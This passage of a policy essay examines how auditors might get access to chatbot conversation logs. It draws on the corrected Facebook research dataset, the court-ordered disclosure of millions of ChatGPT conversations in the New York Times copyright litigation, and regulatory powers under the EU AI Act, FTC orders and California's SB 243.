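Some findings still held after the data were corrected. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis in *Addendum to: Research note*. They had found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset, compared with 2.5% in a representative sample of Facebook use from the research firm Nielsen. They attributed the gap to the rule that excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. With the missing users restored, the share fell to 7%, so the dataset still overstated fake news, but by a factor of about three instead of four. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate deception.

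In the first version of their study, fake news made up 7% of clicks in the Nielsen data under the 100-share rule but 10% in Facebook's dataset, and they couldn't fully explain the difference. The gap was a clue to the error, because the two figures matched after the correction. An auditor could similarly check a chatbot developer's log against donated chat histories, if the auditor filtered the histories by the same rules as the log.

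Researchers still use the Facebook dataset. Giglietto and Giada Marino used it in *Beyond the share button* (2026) to examine how 130,448 widely shared links reached their audiences.

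## When a court or regulator orders access

A court can order a company to hand over its records and penalise it for destroying them, whereas the researchers who studied Facebook had to take the data the company chose to give them. Outsiders obtained the largest known collection of a chatbot's production logs through a court order. In a copyright dispute, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and later another 88 million. The users weren't parties to the case, and most have probably never heard of it.

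### Keeping what users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The court has since combined 16 such lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. OpenAI relies on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. Both sides' arguments therefore depend on ChatGPT's answers, which the logs record.

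OpenAI was still deleting some of those logs. In January 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, to make the company keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed the company to keep, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

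In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the programmer Simon Willison called the court order "very worrying". He noted that it covered temporary chats and API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in late September 2025. Whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it applied is still in dispute.

### How the plaintiffs chose 20 million conversations

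OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage and must decompress them to search anything beyond a few details, such as the date. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but disagreed about its size. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and asked the court for 120 million in July, before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August, they sent OpenAI their selection, which they had made using metadata (details about each conversation, without its text). An auditor would also want to choose conversations this way.

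The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The tenant on the property website would therefore be missing again. The sample also left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

### OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself

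In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It would find them with agreed search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in a publisher's articles. It would use classifiers to count kinds of use in the remaining conversations without showing anyone the text.

To choose a sample size, the publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Nobody had yet searched the sample to check this estimate, but OpenAI (2025) treated it as a concession that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the publishers' claims.

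The publishers refused the offer and asked for all 20 million. They argued that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. They also said their experts needed the outputs themselves to study how ChatGPT delivers news, how people use it and how often its answers contain made-up information, according to *OpenAI slams court order*, a November 2025 report. A search for matching words would do little to answer these questions and would also miss an article that ChatGPT had thoroughly paraphrased.

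A more general problem with such offers, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, is that if one side controls the search software and decides what counts as a match, the other can't check whether the results are complete or test a different explanation. An auditor who receives only a developer's totals has the same problem.

OpenAI's proposal was nevertheless close to a good audit design, in which software reads the conversations and people see only those they need. It lacked proof that the search was done honestly. Sealed hardware could have run the publishers' own search terms without showing them to OpenAI, which would have answered the objection about legal strategy. This wouldn't have helped experts who didn't yet know what to search for.

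### Why the court ordered the whole sample

In another *Order*, dated 7 November 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to hand over the full sample. She found that the company hadn't explained why the existing protective order and the removal of identifiers were not enough to protect users. A protective order limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it.

Wang also pointed to a California case, Concord Music Group v. Anthropic, in which music publishers obtained an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so that court never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for the whole sample.

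American courts limit evidence-gathering to what is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. When OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, she found that conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people use ChatGPT for. On proportionality, she called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but found the burden on users minimal, given the protective order, the removal of identifiers and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million.

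Her point about relevance resembles the running audit's need for a denominator. But an auditor can count honest answers without reading them, and OpenAI argued that the publishers could do the same with classifiers.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on SEC v. Rajaratnam, in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people on those calls, because they had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI and because nobody questioned the company's right to hold them. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive method.

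Stein could overturn Wang only for a clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to decide whether the full sample was the best solution. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge might reasonably have accepted OpenAI's proposal. In a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, a judge in the same court ordered the company to use search terms because unfiltered chats would expose too much irrelevant personal information.

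### The users who had no say

OpenAI (2025) argued that users had no opportunity to object to the disclosure, and that its software wasn't designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone, such as medical facts or a trading strategy. It also pointed out that the court had protected the Times's own chats with OpenAI's models from disclosure, although they contained similarly sensitive material. It cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 anonymised users as an example of the risk of identification. Two New York Times reporters had identified one of those users.

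In a letter opposing reconsideration, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. It later emerged that OpenAI had already gathered 78 million de-identified conversations for its own research by June 2023. But users' privacy interests don't depend on OpenAI's motives. When OpenAI's interests differ from theirs, for example because it wants to settle, nobody else in court represents them.

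Stein's argument about voluntary disclosure is a weak answer to this. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an immigration problem has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. Asking 20 million people individually would have been impractical, particularly once their identifiers were gone, but the court could have appointed an independent lawyer to speak for users or invited a privacy organisation to comment on the safeguards.

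### What the safeguards did in practice

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this was over a thousand for each of 15.4 million logs, and that the company had added so many layers of redaction that the data was unusable. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), this version still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their work. An auditor should therefore test the masking software on a few hundred conversations before the developer runs it on millions.

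The sample also changed before the publishers received it. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had chosen because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They describe the total as 10% of the sample, although the two figures add up to about 9%. Their expert concluded that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. The figures behind this conclusion are not public.

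Even 9% could matter a great deal, because the publishers expected at most 1,200 relevant conversations in the sample and OpenAI had replaced more than 1.7 million. If the deleted chats were even slightly more likely to contain a copied article, the measured rate would be too low, and nobody can check that now. A published fingerprint of each conversation on the list would have shown which ones disappeared, but it couldn't have been used to recover them.

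OpenAI had at first made the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which both sides called the "sandbox". In November 2024, the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. Auditors who use a developer's reading room should therefore keep their own copy of any code and results that the privacy rules allow them to take out.

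The protective order gave the 20 million chats much of the protection they would otherwise have gotten from a locked room. It relies on legal penalties, so it can discourage an expert from misusing a conversation but can't stop the expert from reading it.

### Another 88 million conversations

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations from two collections that had come to light during the case. OpenAI had made both collections before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential conference that Friday. The public therefore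 doesn't know what extra safeguards, if any, apply to the additional conversations.

The older conversations are probably better for finding copied articles, because no filter had blocked them. For the same reason, they can't show how often ChatGPT copies articles now. They also contain no examples of ChatGPT looking up news online, so the publishers still depend on the 20 million conversations for that part of their case.

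OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco testified again in April, after Wang found that he had been poorly prepared for his first deposition and that the company's lawyers had obstructed it. The publishers say he admitted that OpenAI could search large collections of chats and had already searched them for the publishers' articles, although the company had told the court for two years that it had no such tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that most of this testimony is blacked out in the public documents.

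On 9 July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations and by treating it as proven that the logs contain substantial copying of their work. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to rewrite history and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars handing over evidence.

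More documents became public in September, but the coverage was about executives' emails and testimony. In one message, the head of ChatGPT described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). At the start of November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

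No rate of copying measured from the logs appears to be public. If the court grants the penalty the publishers want, it will declare the copying substantial without measuring it. Readers could easily mistake that declaration for a finding based on 108 million conversations.

### Why a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an audit

A plaintiff looks for evidence that helps win the case, while an auditor should report how often a problem occurs, whether or not the result embarrasses the developer. If the publishers' experts found that ChatGPT almost never copied articles, the publishers would have no reason to publicise it. OpenAI would, but the protective order restricts what both sides can publish. If the parties settle, the results might never become public.

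Lawsuits are also slow. By July 2026, the publishers had counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences over their complaints about OpenAI's conduct. An auditor needs a legal claim before a court will order access. Someone harmed by an assistant may have one, but an organisation that only wants to know how often the assistant lies probably doesn't.

A sample as large as the one in the lawsuit would help the running audit only modestly. At the rates found earlier, 20 million conversations would contain about 40,000 sincere questions. If the auditor knew the grader's error rates exactly, the 95% interval for denials would narrow from 0.4%–1.8% to roughly 1.0%–1.3%. But the sample would still lack conversations from app builders' products, and a few hundred of those would probably help the auditor more than the additional 19 million consumer chats.

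### What regulators can demand

A regulator can ask questions without first winning a lawsuit, and it can act for people who would never sue. But as of December 2026, none of the main American and European rules gives outside auditors a general right to inspect a chatbot's conversations.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | In force | Possibly, if the Commission needs them to check compliance |
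| EU AI Act, logging by high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for most of these systems | Sometimes, but ordinary assistants are mostly outside it |
| US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders | Issued to seven companies | Mainly asks how companies handle them |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force, with reports due from July 2027 | Only through a count |
| US bills on frontier AI | Not law | Depends on the final wording |

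The EU's AI Act treats models such as the one behind ChatGPT as general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers of these models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

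Article 92 gives the Commission's experts access to the model, so they could send it test prompts but would not automatically see its answers to real users. Article 91 is broader, and the Commission could argue that it needs figures from a log, or even transcripts, to check how a provider manages serious risks. The provider would probably reply that totals are enough, as OpenAI did in New York.

The Act's logging duties are of limited use for auditing general assistants. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and give authorities access on request. But a general assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, and a record of events needn't include the full text of a conversation.

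Article 50, the duty to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI, may be more useful for the running audit's question. The authorities that enforce it can use the EU's general product rules to require companies to provide data on compliance. In principle, an authority could ask a company how often its assistant had claimed to be human, and ask for the evidence. This route seems to be untested for chat logs, and the GDPR would still limit what the authority could collect or pass to an auditor.

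The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, especially harm to children, and how they use or share what people say in conversations.

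The answers could reveal what a company already measures in its logs. They would not let the FTC's staff draw their own sample, though the agency could make more specific demands in an investigation of a particular company. Section 6(b) studies can also take years. The FTC sent such orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In that much time, a chatbot developer would have replaced its models several times.

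California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports can't include personal information.

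This count measures what the chatbot did in real conversations, so it is a small step towards the kind of audit described here. But it doesn't include how many people needed a referral, so a company that reports 10,000 referrals may have helped nearly all of them or missed nine out of ten. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the assistant that told the tenant it was a person.

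People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for damages, and their lawyers could then ask a court for the relevant logs. If the case were about one user's chats, that user could agree to disclose them. A case about a company's general practice would raise the same problem as the publishers' lawsuit, because most of the conversations would belong to people who weren't involved in the case.

Congress is considering broader government powers over AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

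Evaluators who worked inside a company could notice missing records much sooner than the publishers did. They could also watch staff draw a sample, or run their own grader on the company's servers without removing any conversations. But working there wouldn't by itself entitle them to read users' chats. Congress would need to say whether they may examine production logs as well as unreleased models, and how that power fits with the Stored Communications Act. It would also have to decide whether they could publish a rate the company disliked.
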